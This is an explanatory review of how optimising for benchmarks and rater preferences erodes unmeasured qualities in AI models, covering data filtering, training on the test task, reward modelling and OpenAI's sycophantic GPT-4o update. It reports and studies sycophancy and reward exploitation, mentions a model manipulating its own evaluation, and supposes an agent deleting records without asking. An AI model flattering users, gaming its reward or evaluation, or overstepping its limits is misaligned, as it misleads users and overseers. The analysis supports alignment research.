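The theorem guarantees some loss whenever $\lambda$ is above zero, but the loss can be tiny. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the total falls by only about 0.1%. The size of $\lambda$ therefore matters in practice, and the 0.8 used here is just an illustration. Wang and Huang suggest estimating $\lambda$ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without an evaluation. This would probably underestimate $\lambda$ for a trained model, because its learned behaviour persists when it isn't being evaluated.

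The loss in the theorem is also relative to an ideal division of the same budget, whereas an earlier model may have had a smaller budget. If $\lambda$ stays at 0.8 while the budget doubles from 1 to 2, the unmeasured quality rises from 0.20 to 0.28 and the measured one from 0.98 to 1.39. Both budgets are divided badly, but a user comparing the two models would see neglect rather than decline, because neither quality has fallen.

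The unmeasured quality falls in absolute terms only if the weights shift towards the score faster than the budget grows. If developers start from the even split and raise $\lambda$ to 0.8, the budget must grow 13-fold before the unmeasured quality regains its old level. The total recovers much sooner, at a budget of 1.44, so somebody who only cared about the total would soon be better off. But somebody who can't do without the unmeasured quality, like the homeowner with a punctual but careless builder, would still be worse off at that point.

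The model also yields an index, $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$, meant to predict which qualities an AI system will neglect. Whether a measured quality gets less than its ideal effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other qualities. Wang and Huang wrongly claim that this happens whenever the index is below 1. If the evaluation's weight on passing tests drops to 0.9 in the example, its index is 0.92, but passing tests still gets about 95% of the effort instead of the ideal half.

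### When the omitted qualities fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reaches a harsher conclusion because it assumes that the objective drives all behaviour. A person values $L$ attributes of the world, but the objective includes only $J < L$ of them. Each attribute has a minimum value, and a shared constraint prevents them from all increasing forever.

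If the optimisation converges, every attribute that the objective omits ends up at its minimum. This is because, if one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

That outcome need not be terrible. The main theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up worse off than any level one cares to name, whichever attributes the designer chose to mention:

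- The states that are both possible and at least as good as any given level form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.
- The optimiser pushes the objective all the way to its highest possible value, or upwards without limit if it has none.

One of the paper's examples is a social media feed whose owner values advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. The objective includes only revenue and engagement, and the optimiser raises them together. The total rises to 20, when all four are at 5, then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement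 reach 7.1 and the other two reach zero. Somebody watching only revenue and engagement would see improvement throughout.

In this version the damage stops at 14.1, because I have not let any attribute go below zero.

 

Some unmeasured abilities have a natural minimum like this. For example, an assistant can't ask fewer than zero questions. But the harm an agent can do by deleting a customer's records without asking has no obvious limit, so the theorem's harsher conclusion is more relevant to cases like that.

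### Drift and the choice between equal scores

A quality can also change when a better score does not require giving it up. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the kind they trained on. These models may still behave very differently elsewhere.

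In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On the standard test the classifiers averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The standard scores did little to predict which classifiers would do best on the pixelated images. The researchers found a similar problem in models that detect eye disease. Two of these models gave similarly reliable probabilities for images from the four types of camera in the training data, but their reliability differed on images from a fifth type that the training data did not include.

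This suggests a way to tell drift from the other two routes. D'Amour and colleagues reason that identically trained models should share the same defect if the score conflicts with good behaviour, but should vary if the score is neutral. A developer could therefore repeat a training stage with several seeds and check whether an unmeasured ability falls in every run or only in some. Repeating all of pretraining would usually cost too much, but repeating a short later stage may not.

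Newer evidence on language models is more encouraging. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the predictions of models that differed only in their seeds. The larger models' predictions diverged, then grew more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' predictions never reconverged. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words than for common ones. The seed may therefore matter less in larger models, but next-word prediction is exactly what pretraining optimises, so these results are weak evidence about whether an assistant will ask a question.

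An ability can also vary between models without declining on average. Drift lowers the average only if the model starts out better at that ability than a typical model with the same benchmark score. This seems likely for a model that has already learned a lot from human writing, since random changes to a good habit will more often damage it than improve it.

In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, with 2 million parameters (adjustable numbers), on four tasks in turn: adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a variant of addition. As it learned each new task, its accuracy on the earlier ones collapsed. They then repeated the training, but before each new task they had the model generate examples of the old ones and mixed these into the training data. This time it forgot nothing. The same network evidently had room for all four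 tasks, so the first version lost its abilities through drift rather than a lack of space.

### Penalties that a larger budget can't fix

Wang and Huang's model gives every covered quality a positive weight, so it leaves out penalties, but the worked example is easy to extend to include them. If the evaluation gives asking questions a weight of $r_2$, the effective weight becomes $0.8\, r_2 + 0.2$, which reaches zero when $r_2$ is −0.25. With that penalty or a larger one, the best allocation puts no effort into asking, however large the budget, whereas a 13-fold increase was enough to make up for competition.

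A model can lose marks for useful behaviour because of the data as well as a badly written test. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors draw around lesions they already suspect. A classifier that ignored the ink would score lower on that data but be more useful to a doctor who hasn't yet made a diagnosis. Similarly, if an evaluation favours longer answers but users want short ones, a model loses marks for being concise.

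### Which variants of Goodhart's law apply

Competition, drift and penalty describe what happens to a quality that a score omits or gets wrong, while Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's law describe how the relationship between a measure and a goal breaks down. The two classifications overlap, but their categories do not match one to one.

The regressional variant comes from noise. In the simplest case, $M = G + \text{noise}$, where $M$ is the measure and $G$ the goal. If $G$ and the noise follow normal distributions with mean zero and equal variance, a model that scores 2 points above average can be expected to be only 1 point above average on the goal, because part of its score is luck. This happens whenever a developer picks the best of several versions by an imperfect score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to picking basketball players by height alone, and considers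 it the easiest variant to deal with, since one can expect less from a high score.

With noise like this, a higher score still means a better model on average, so the regressional variant alone doesn't explain erosion. But this depends on the noise. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that which form applies depends on how often the gap between measure and goal is very large.

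The extremal variant occurs when optimisation pushes a measure beyond the range in which it tracked the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. Competition often takes this form. In the social media example, revenue and total value rise together until all four attributes are equal, then diverge.

The causal variant occurs only when somebody intervenes, rather than just choosing among existing options. If pupils who do well on one test tend to do well on another, teaching them general test-taking skills may weaken the relationship between the two scores. The same could happen with AI. Coding scores and contextual judgement may have risen together in past models because larger models with more data were better at both. Training specifically on coding tasks raises the coding score without that shared cause, so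 judgement may no longer improve with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives another example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and training then produces longer answers that are no better.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals, such as a company that trains for a benchmark because customers or regulators rely on it. The contractors in Texarkana who taught the test items are a similar case. The variant may also apply to a model that deliberately manipulates its own evaluation. The extremal and causal variants are the most relevant here, however, because erosion can happen without any intent to deceive.

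### Qualities that help each other, and stopping early

All of these results weaken if working on a measured quality also improves an unmeasured one. An agent that reads a program carefully is more likely both to pass the tests and to notice the tax export. *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) uses information theory to reach a similar conclusion, that related tasks can reuse the same capacity while weakly related tasks compete for it.

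In the worked example, if a tenth of the effort on passing tests also counts as effort on asking good questions, and the evaluation drives 0.8 of behaviour, the unmeasured quality still falls to 0.32, well below its ideal level of 0.69. But if half of the effort carries over, the ideal allocation already puts everything into passing tests, so the evaluation changes nothing. The imperfect overlap removes the loss entirely in this case, although Wang and Huang think that such an overlap only reduces it.

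One ability can help another without being helped in return, as the title of *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) suggests. Some unmeasured qualities probably get little help from the measured ones. For example, an agent that reads carefully may notice an ambiguity but still not stop to ask about it.

Stopping early can also prevent the loss. In the social media example, an owner who stopped when the total reached 20 would have gained from the optimisation. In one sense, real training always stops early. Maier and colleagues point out that a trained model never fully achieves its objective, because the network can't represent every possible solution, the data are limited and the algorithm finds only an approximate answer. Real training therefore never strictly meets the main theorem's requirement of complete optimisation.

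However, Maier and colleagues also argue that nobody can locate the turning point in advance. Developers could find it afterwards by measuring the omitted qualities, but those qualities would then no longer be omitted. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer another solution, which is to keep updating the objective to include the attributes that currently offer the most value for the resources they use. If the optimiser doesn't waste resources and moves slowly enough between updates, every step improves total value. Replacing old benchmarks could work similarly if the new ones cover what users currently lack most.

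### Does a network divide a fixed budget?

Parts of AI development clearly have a budget. A company has a limited number of engineers and training runs, and an agent has a limited number of turns. Wang and Huang justify their budget by pointing out that a model has finite computing power when it answers. It is less obvious that training a network divides up a fixed amount of capacity.

Very simple networks do behave this way. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) studies toy networks with more features to represent than neurons. The best solution divides capacity so that giving any feature a little more would reduce the error by the same amount, which is the first-order condition in Wang and Huang's model. The exceptions are the most important features, which get a full share, and the least important, which get nothing.

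*Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) found similar competition during training. In its toy setting, a network keeps the features that reduce the error most, and how much a feature contributes depends partly on how often its task appears. Small networks learned a little about a rare task each time they saw it, then lost it as updates for common tasks overwrote it. In larger networks, the common tasks soon needed only weak updates, so the network retained what it had learned about the rare task until that task appeared again.

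The team then added artificial tasks to the pretraining data of language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. Updates from ordinary text often interfered with a 20-million-parameter model's learning of an artificial task, but this interference was close to zero in a model with 1 billion parameters. The experiments didn't include models with more than 4 billion parameters or models trained for unusually long, so they can't show how much competition remains in today's leading systems. If a network is short of capacity, though, contextual judgement looks vulnerable, because situations in which a model should ask a question are probably rare in the data and contribute little to the score.

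How much a network has already learned matters as well as its size. Marek and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 6 million parameters, one on about 20 tokens per parameter and the other on about 17,000. They then trained both on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their existing predictions. The lightly trained model improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The heavily trained one could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. Developers sometimes train small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter because small models are cheap to run, so competition between abilities may be a problem in those models.

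When a network has spare capacity, most of the forgetting seems avoidable. The same team trained a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and the model lost accuracy on three tests of science and general knowledge. Penalising changes to its predictions on general text during training almost eliminated the loss, and the model still learned Verilog. The budget therefore fairly describes a small network that is nearly full, but in a network with spare capacity, drift is the more likely cause of forgetting. All three tests have fixed answers, so they don't measure whether the penalty would preserve a habit such as asking clarifying questions.

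## How benchmarks shape the data a model learns from

If a network short of capacity retains mainly what appears often in its training data, then how well it learns good judgement depends partly on how often that data contains examples of it. Developers usually choose training data by how well models trained on it score on benchmarks, so a benchmark can shape a model even if none of its questions leak into the data.

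### From web crawl to training set

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that began in 2007. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues turned 96 of its snapshots into a training set, described in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024). They extracted the text from each page and removed adult sites, pages not in English, gibberish and repetitive text, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot left 20 trillion. Further filters based on features such as punctuation and line length left 15 trillion.

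The team tested each step by training two small models, each with 1.71 billion parameters, on every version of the data and averaging their scores on eight benchmarks. They had picked benchmarks whose scores varied little between runs, rose steadily during training and were above chance even for small models. These requirements are sensible, but all eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests. A test of whether a model asks clarifying questions would have failed the requirements, because a small model that has only been pretrained can barely hold a conversation.

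The team noticed that models trained on an older dataset, C4, scored better on HellaSwag, a test of picking the most likely ending for a short description of everyday events. To catch up, they adopted most of C4's filtering rules. They then drew up 16 rules of their own and kept the three that most improved the average score. One discards a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, and another does so if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. They probably also removed a lot of poems and chat logs, but the team could not tell from its eight benchmarks whether that mattered.

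Developers rely on scores partly because their intuitions about good data are often wrong. Penedo and colleagues expected that removing duplicates across all the snapshots would help. But in one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of text that remained was worse than the 90% that had been removed, which they confirmed by reading samples.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, likewise found that human judgements of quality were of little use for picking training data. They set up a competition in which every team filters the same pool of text, trains the same model on the result and tests it on 53 tasks. Their own best filter was a simple classifier based on words and pairs of words. They trained it with instructions and responses from the OpenHermes 2.5 dataset and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as good examples, and random web pages as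 bad ones. They kept the 10% of documents that it scored highest.

They chose both the examples and the cutoff by benchmark score. On their main average, which covers 22 tasks, the chosen examples gave 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping 10% of documents gave 41.0, compared with 39.8 for keeping 15%. But on the average of all 53 tasks, the two cutoffs were nearly equal, at 21.4 and 21.5, so the case for the stricter cutoff depended on which average the team looked at.

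Leaked questions don't seem to explain the gains. When the team removed text that matched MMLU questions, the model's MMLU score rose slightly, from 51.8 to 52.7. But the finished model was weaker at code and mathematics than at understanding language, which Li and colleagues attribute to their focus on language understanding. Developers can easily fix this kind of neglect by adding code and mathematics to the data, provided they have tests that reveal it.

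### Benchmark-targeted ranking

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, makes the target explicit. Since developers already revise their filters until scores rise, the researchers asked what would happen if they selected text directly for its similarity to benchmark questions. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking, has five steps:

1. Take a sample of 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and more than 14,000 examples from the benchmarks' training questions. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
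2. For each benchmark example $i$, rank the documents by similarity. Document $j$ gets the rank $r_{ij}$.
3. Score each document by its best rank, $S_j = \max_i v(r_{ij})$, where $v$ is larger for better ranks. A document that closely matches one question therefore beats a document that vaguely resembles thousands.
4. Train a simple classifier to tell the top tenth of the sample from the rest.
5. Run the classifier on the whole pool and keep the best-scoring tenth of the tokens.

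To reach the top tenth, a document had to be among the roughly 200 closest to some benchmark example. Even these documents were only moderately similar to the questions, so the method mostly selects text on related subjects or in a related style, not copies. Using the test questions as targets made almost no difference (62.4 against 62.3 on average).

The researchers then trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. They tested the models on a set of ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, and on another set of 39 different tests.

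| How the team chose the text | Average on the ten | Average on the 39 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter from Li and colleagues | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks gave the best score on them but only the third-best on the 39. The researchers cite this as an example of Goodhart's law, and they found the same pattern in a second pool of web text.

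The 39 tests were truly held out only for the model that came third. The model that scored 46.4 was targeted at them, and they come from the suite that Li and colleagues used to develop their filter. This makes the comparison a little unfair to the third model, but it supports the point that a filter does best on the tests its makers had in mind. The comparison doesn't show any model losing an ability, because the team trained each one from scratch. The 2.1-point gap between 44.2 and 46.3 is the improvement that the same amount of training could have achieved with different text.

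The trade-offs are much larger with a single target. In shorter runs of 140 billion tokens, the researchers targeted each of the ten benchmarks separately. The table shows results from four of these runs and from one that targeted all ten together.

| Target | HellaSwag | MMLU | TriviaQA | WinoGrande | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 61.5 | 28.7 | 15.6 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
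| MMLU | 50.8 | 53.0 | 25.3 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 50.4 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| WinoGrande | 59.8 | 27.7 | 21.7 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 59.9 | 48.9 | 40.4 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

The model that targeted only HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing among the four options scores 25. Targeting one test did help with related tests. For example, targeting a set of school science questions also raised scores on other tests of knowledge. But five of the ten models trained on text selected for a single test had a lower average score than a model trained on unfiltered text, which scored 56.0.

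### Varied targets and larger models

The same study gives equally good reasons for optimism. The model trained on data selected for the 39 varied benchmarks, rather than the ten standard ones, still scored 65.0 on those ten, slightly above the 64.8 achieved with the usual filter. In the second pool its lead was larger, at 66.6 to 65.9.

The variety of targets seems to have made the difference. When the researchers added targets one at a time, average scores on the ten standard tests stayed flat for the first five targets and then rose steadily. The researchers also tried targeting sources that people consider good. In the shorter runs, text similar to English Wikipedia gave an average of 55.9 and text similar to the code site GitHub gave 52.3, neither better than unfiltered text. Targeting the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9. A broad enough collection of tests may therefore be a better guide to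 useful text than a developer's idea of quality, and varied targets look like a plausible safeguard.

Larger models also needed less filtering. The researchers compared keeping 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the tokens. The strictest filter worked best at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations of training, but they predict that keeping 30% is best at $10^{23}$. As a smooth curve, the best percentage to keep is roughly

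$$F = 4 \times 10^{-5} \times C^{0.25}$$

where $C$ is the number of operations. If this continues to hold, the largest models can learn from a wide range of text and the trade-off may mostly disappear. But the models behind the curve used at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so the figure for $10^{23}$ is already a projection. The shift was also much more gradual when a model of fixed size trained on more and more text, as small models often do.

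Developers of large models may have to filter lightly anyway, because the top tenth of the second pool contains only 630 billion tokens and production models typically train on more than 15 trillion. But developers could repeat the best text instead of returning to more varied data. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of German text beat a single pass over a larger, less filtered one, and the advantage lasted through seven passes.

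The Apple study used benchmarks to measure all 39 held-out abilities. It is good evidence that targeting some tests lowers performance on others, but it can't show a loss in an ability that no test measures. The study also didn't cover post-training, so the differences might shrink once each model has been trained as an assistant.

### What the filters discard

Researchers can also look for losses outside the benchmarks by examining the text that filters remove. Penedo and colleagues did this for FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of their data. They had an AI model rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. With the same amount of training, the filtering raised a model's MMLU score from 33% to 37% and its score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

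FineWeb-Edu contained relatively more text about education, history and politics than the full dataset, and less about business, finance, law, entertainment and travel. A model would probably learn from business and legal text why a shop cares about tax figures it has already filed. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia, academic papers and code, while the model trained on the full dataset was generally better at predicting ordinary web pages, Reddit posts and tweets in African American English. Because the two models differed only in their data, this is some of the clearest evidence that a filter can raise benchmark scores while weakening something else. However, a model that predicts a tweet well may still not understand what its author needs.

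Different filters also improve scores on different tests. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that training on FineWeb-Edu gave better scores on MMLU and ARC, while the dataset from Li and colleagues did better on HellaSwag and another test of common sense. The *SmolLM2* team then looked for a good mixture of the two datasets.

The filter from Li and colleagues may be biased against text that doesn't read like questions and answers. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined a classifier built the same way and found unexpected mistakes, which suggested that it had learned to treat such text, including news articles, as low quality. If so, the filter may also discard conversations in which somebody asks for more details before answering, though nobody seems to have checked.

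Several studies have examined whether filters remove some groups' language more than others'. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than the English associated with white Americans. A separate classifier labelled 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 as African American Language, but only 0.0009% of those in FineWeb-Edu. These percentages are rough, because native speakers found features of the language in fewer than half of the samples they read that the classifier had picked out of another dataset. Still, classifier error is unlikely to explain all of a 200-fold difference.

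Deas and colleagues suspect that benchmarks contribute to the filtering of African American Language out of training data. Common benchmarks draw on sources like video captions and academic exams, which rarely contain it, so keeping it in the data does little to raise a model's scores. This is plausible, but the study examined what filters remove, not why developers chose them.

Filters had similar biases before developers tuned them so closely to benchmarks. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) studied the kind of filter used for GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, which treated Wikipedia, books and news as examples of good writing. The filter gave higher scores to American high school newspaper articles from schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas, as *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) recounts. Its scores also didn't match other signs of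 quality, such as truthfulness or a Pulitzer prize, according to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide. Benchmarks are therefore only one source of such biases, but adding tests in more kinds of English would at least give developers a reason to notice them.

### Training on the test task

Developers can also raise scores by training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". It differs from contamination because the training data does not include the test questions. Examples include adding instructions or question-and-answer templates to pretraining data, and choosing that data by its effect on benchmark scores.

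They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers were beginning to report such practices. To allow for differences in computing, they fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the computing used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the point at which scores rise above chance and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computing. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

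The team then gave every model the same extra training, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to about half a point on both tests, apparently because they had already received most of the training that the older ones lacked.

On MMLU, much of that practice was in handling multiple-choice questions. Testers commonly either list a question's four options and ask the model to pick one, or leave out the list and check which answer the model rates as the most likely continuation. On ARC, the newer models led by 12 points with the list and by 0.1 points without it. On MMLU, their lead shrank from about 7 points with the list to less than 1 without it. So they had become better at answering multiple-choice questions without necessarily having learned more about the subjects tested.

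Lack of practice with lists of options may therefore partly explain why the model that targeted only HellaSwag scored 28.7 on MMLU. But that model also scored 15.6 on TriviaQA, which has no options to choose from, while the model that targeted TriviaQA scored 48.8. This suggests that the HellaSwag model lacked knowledge too.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't regard training on the test task as cheating. They compare it to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. The researchers think the best remedy is to give all models the same preparation before comparing them. Their study shows that scores overstated progress between these models, but it gives no evidence that training on the test task made any of them worse at something else.

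### Benchmark-like questions in mid-training

Instructions and question-and-answer data, which reports were starting to mention in 2023, are now routine in mid-training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, finds that they are increasingly common at this stage. Another survey, *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), reports that making about 1% of the training samples instructions significantly reduces the instruction tuning needed later.

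Some of the data comes directly from benchmarks. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the team had a model write new questions similar in subject and format to the training questions of many public datasets. They left out the test questions. In a trial with 100 billion tokens, adding this data raised the score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 30.8 to 41.9. Most other scores rose by about two points, and mathematics stayed level. The trial can't show whether the 11-point gain on GPQA came from new knowledge or from practice at that kind of question. Giving both versions of the model the same practice, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did, would help to distinguish the two.

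Very small differences in benchmark scores can determine the choice of a model's training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) compared real web text, synthetic questions and answers based on the same kind of text, and a mixture of both. The average scores were 44.0, 44.1 and 43.9. The team chose real web text because it did best on MMLU, by 0.6 points, and on GSM8K, by at most 1.5 points. Differences this small could easily be noise. The two kinds of text might have quite different effects on how a model writes, but none of the six benchmarks measures that.

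Other teams have relied much more on synthetic text. *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a mid-training stage of 1.15 trillion tokens, about 80% of it synthetic and most of it examples of reasoning. The team designed the stage partly to prevent the model from forgetting what it had already learned.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the successor to OLMo 2, describes in unusual detail how a team uses benchmarks to choose data. The team grouped dozens of tests by ability so that they could judge data by its effect on coding in general rather than on one coding test. They dropped tests that were too noisy to guide decisions and held back four benchmarks until after the release. The table compares the new models with their predecessors on two of those four and on some of the tests that guided development.

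| | OLMo 2 7B | Olmo 3 7B | OLMo 2 32B | Olmo 3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding average | 10.4 | 30.7 | 20.5 | 39.7 |
| Mathematics average | 41.7 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 61.9 |
| LBPP, coding (held out) | 3.1 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 21.8 |
| BBH, varied reasoning (held out) | 49.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 77.6 |
| Jeopardy, trivia | 70.8 | 60.4 | 79.1 | 75.3 |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 37.4 | 32.6 | 51.4 | 49.0 |

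All four held-out scores rose at both sizes, so the improvement extended beyond the tests the team was tracking. But both sizes got worse at recalling facts, and the smaller model lost 10 points on trivia. This may be because the team prioritised science, medicine, mathematics and code, but the two generations differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. Anyone choosing between the models can see this trade-off because the team kept trivia in its tests.

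## What preference training rewards and what raters miss

Benchmarks can show that a model has lost some trivia, but they usually don't show that its answers have become tactless or long-winded. Preference training can in principle correct these faults, because a person comparing two answers can respond to anything they notice. But raters often judge quickly and know little about the user's situation, so the training also rewards answers that merely make a good impression.

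### From comparisons to a reward

Developers train the reward model on thousands of raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's researchers made one by taking a language model and replacing its last layer, so that it gave a single score to an answer instead of predicting the next word. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$:

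$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, since otherwise the model might drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used the reward

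$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much their probabilities differ. They set the weight $\beta$ to 0.05. The starting model is usually the instruction-tuned one, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and engineers estimate the penalty by comparing the probabilities that the two models give to each new token.

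Even with this penalty, behaviour can change a lot. If training reaches its optimum, it multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, as Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) set out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief 20% of the time and corrects it 80% of the time. If raters prefer the agreeing answer by 55 to 45, the reward model scores that answer about 0.2 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^4 \approx 55$, so the model agrees 93% of the time. A preference of just 52 to 48 would raise agreement to 55%. If raters preferred the correction by 55 to 45, agreement would fall below 1%. Real training stops short of this optimum, but a slight preference among raters can still produce a strong tendency in the model.

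### What a rater can judge in a minute

A rater can judge an answer's tone, length, format and apparent confidence in a minute, but checking whether the answer is true may take an hour. Like anyone who grades contextual judgement, the rater may also lack facts about the user's situation and can't see how the advice will turn out.

Suppose somebody who has decided to leave their job asks for help with a resignation letter. One answer is a warm, polished letter, and the other is a plainer letter followed by a question about whether leaving now would mean losing a bonus. The rater can see that the first letter reads better, but only the user knows whether the question matters. In the study of legal tasks described earlier, lawyers comparing two answers also seemed to be swayed by length, despite their expertise.

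The choice of rater may matter. For OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), people who had not written the prompts judged which answer the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4 to its predecessor on 70.2% of 5,214 prompts, but they had to guess what each user needed. Users who rate their own conversations know what they need, but they also bring their own misconceptions to the rating. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings make models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with a user against the facts or sound judgement. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, makes a similar suggestion, quoted in Lambert's *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025). The idea is plausible, but neither source tests it.

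Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreement. For factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing responses got a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers generated several new responses and kept the one with the highest reward, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the others. So preference training can also make a model more likely to correct people, if the reward model favours correction. Leading companies' reward models are private and may behave differently.

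The researchers also propose subtracting a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. In the example above, subtracting 0.2 would bring agreement back to 20%. But this requires detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only by omission. The detector would also be another proxy, and training could exploit its mistakes.

### The GPT-4o update

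On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong in unusual detail.

OpenAI typically tests many small changes separately and then combines them into one update. This update changed how the model used feedback and memory, added more recent data, and introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Lambert infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. OpenAI's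 account doesn't confirm this.

The update then went through several kinds of tests:

- Offline evaluations covered mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. They generally looked good, including those of behaviour.
- Safety evaluations mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tracked hallucination and deception, but mainly to measure progress, not to block a release.
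- In A/B tests, a small number of users tried the new version, and OpenAI looked at their ratings, preferences and usage. They seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some worried about its tone and style, and some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged it, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The A/B tests were also a poor check on the new reward, because both used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If training had made the model better at earning a thumbs-up, the tests would have counted that as an improvement.

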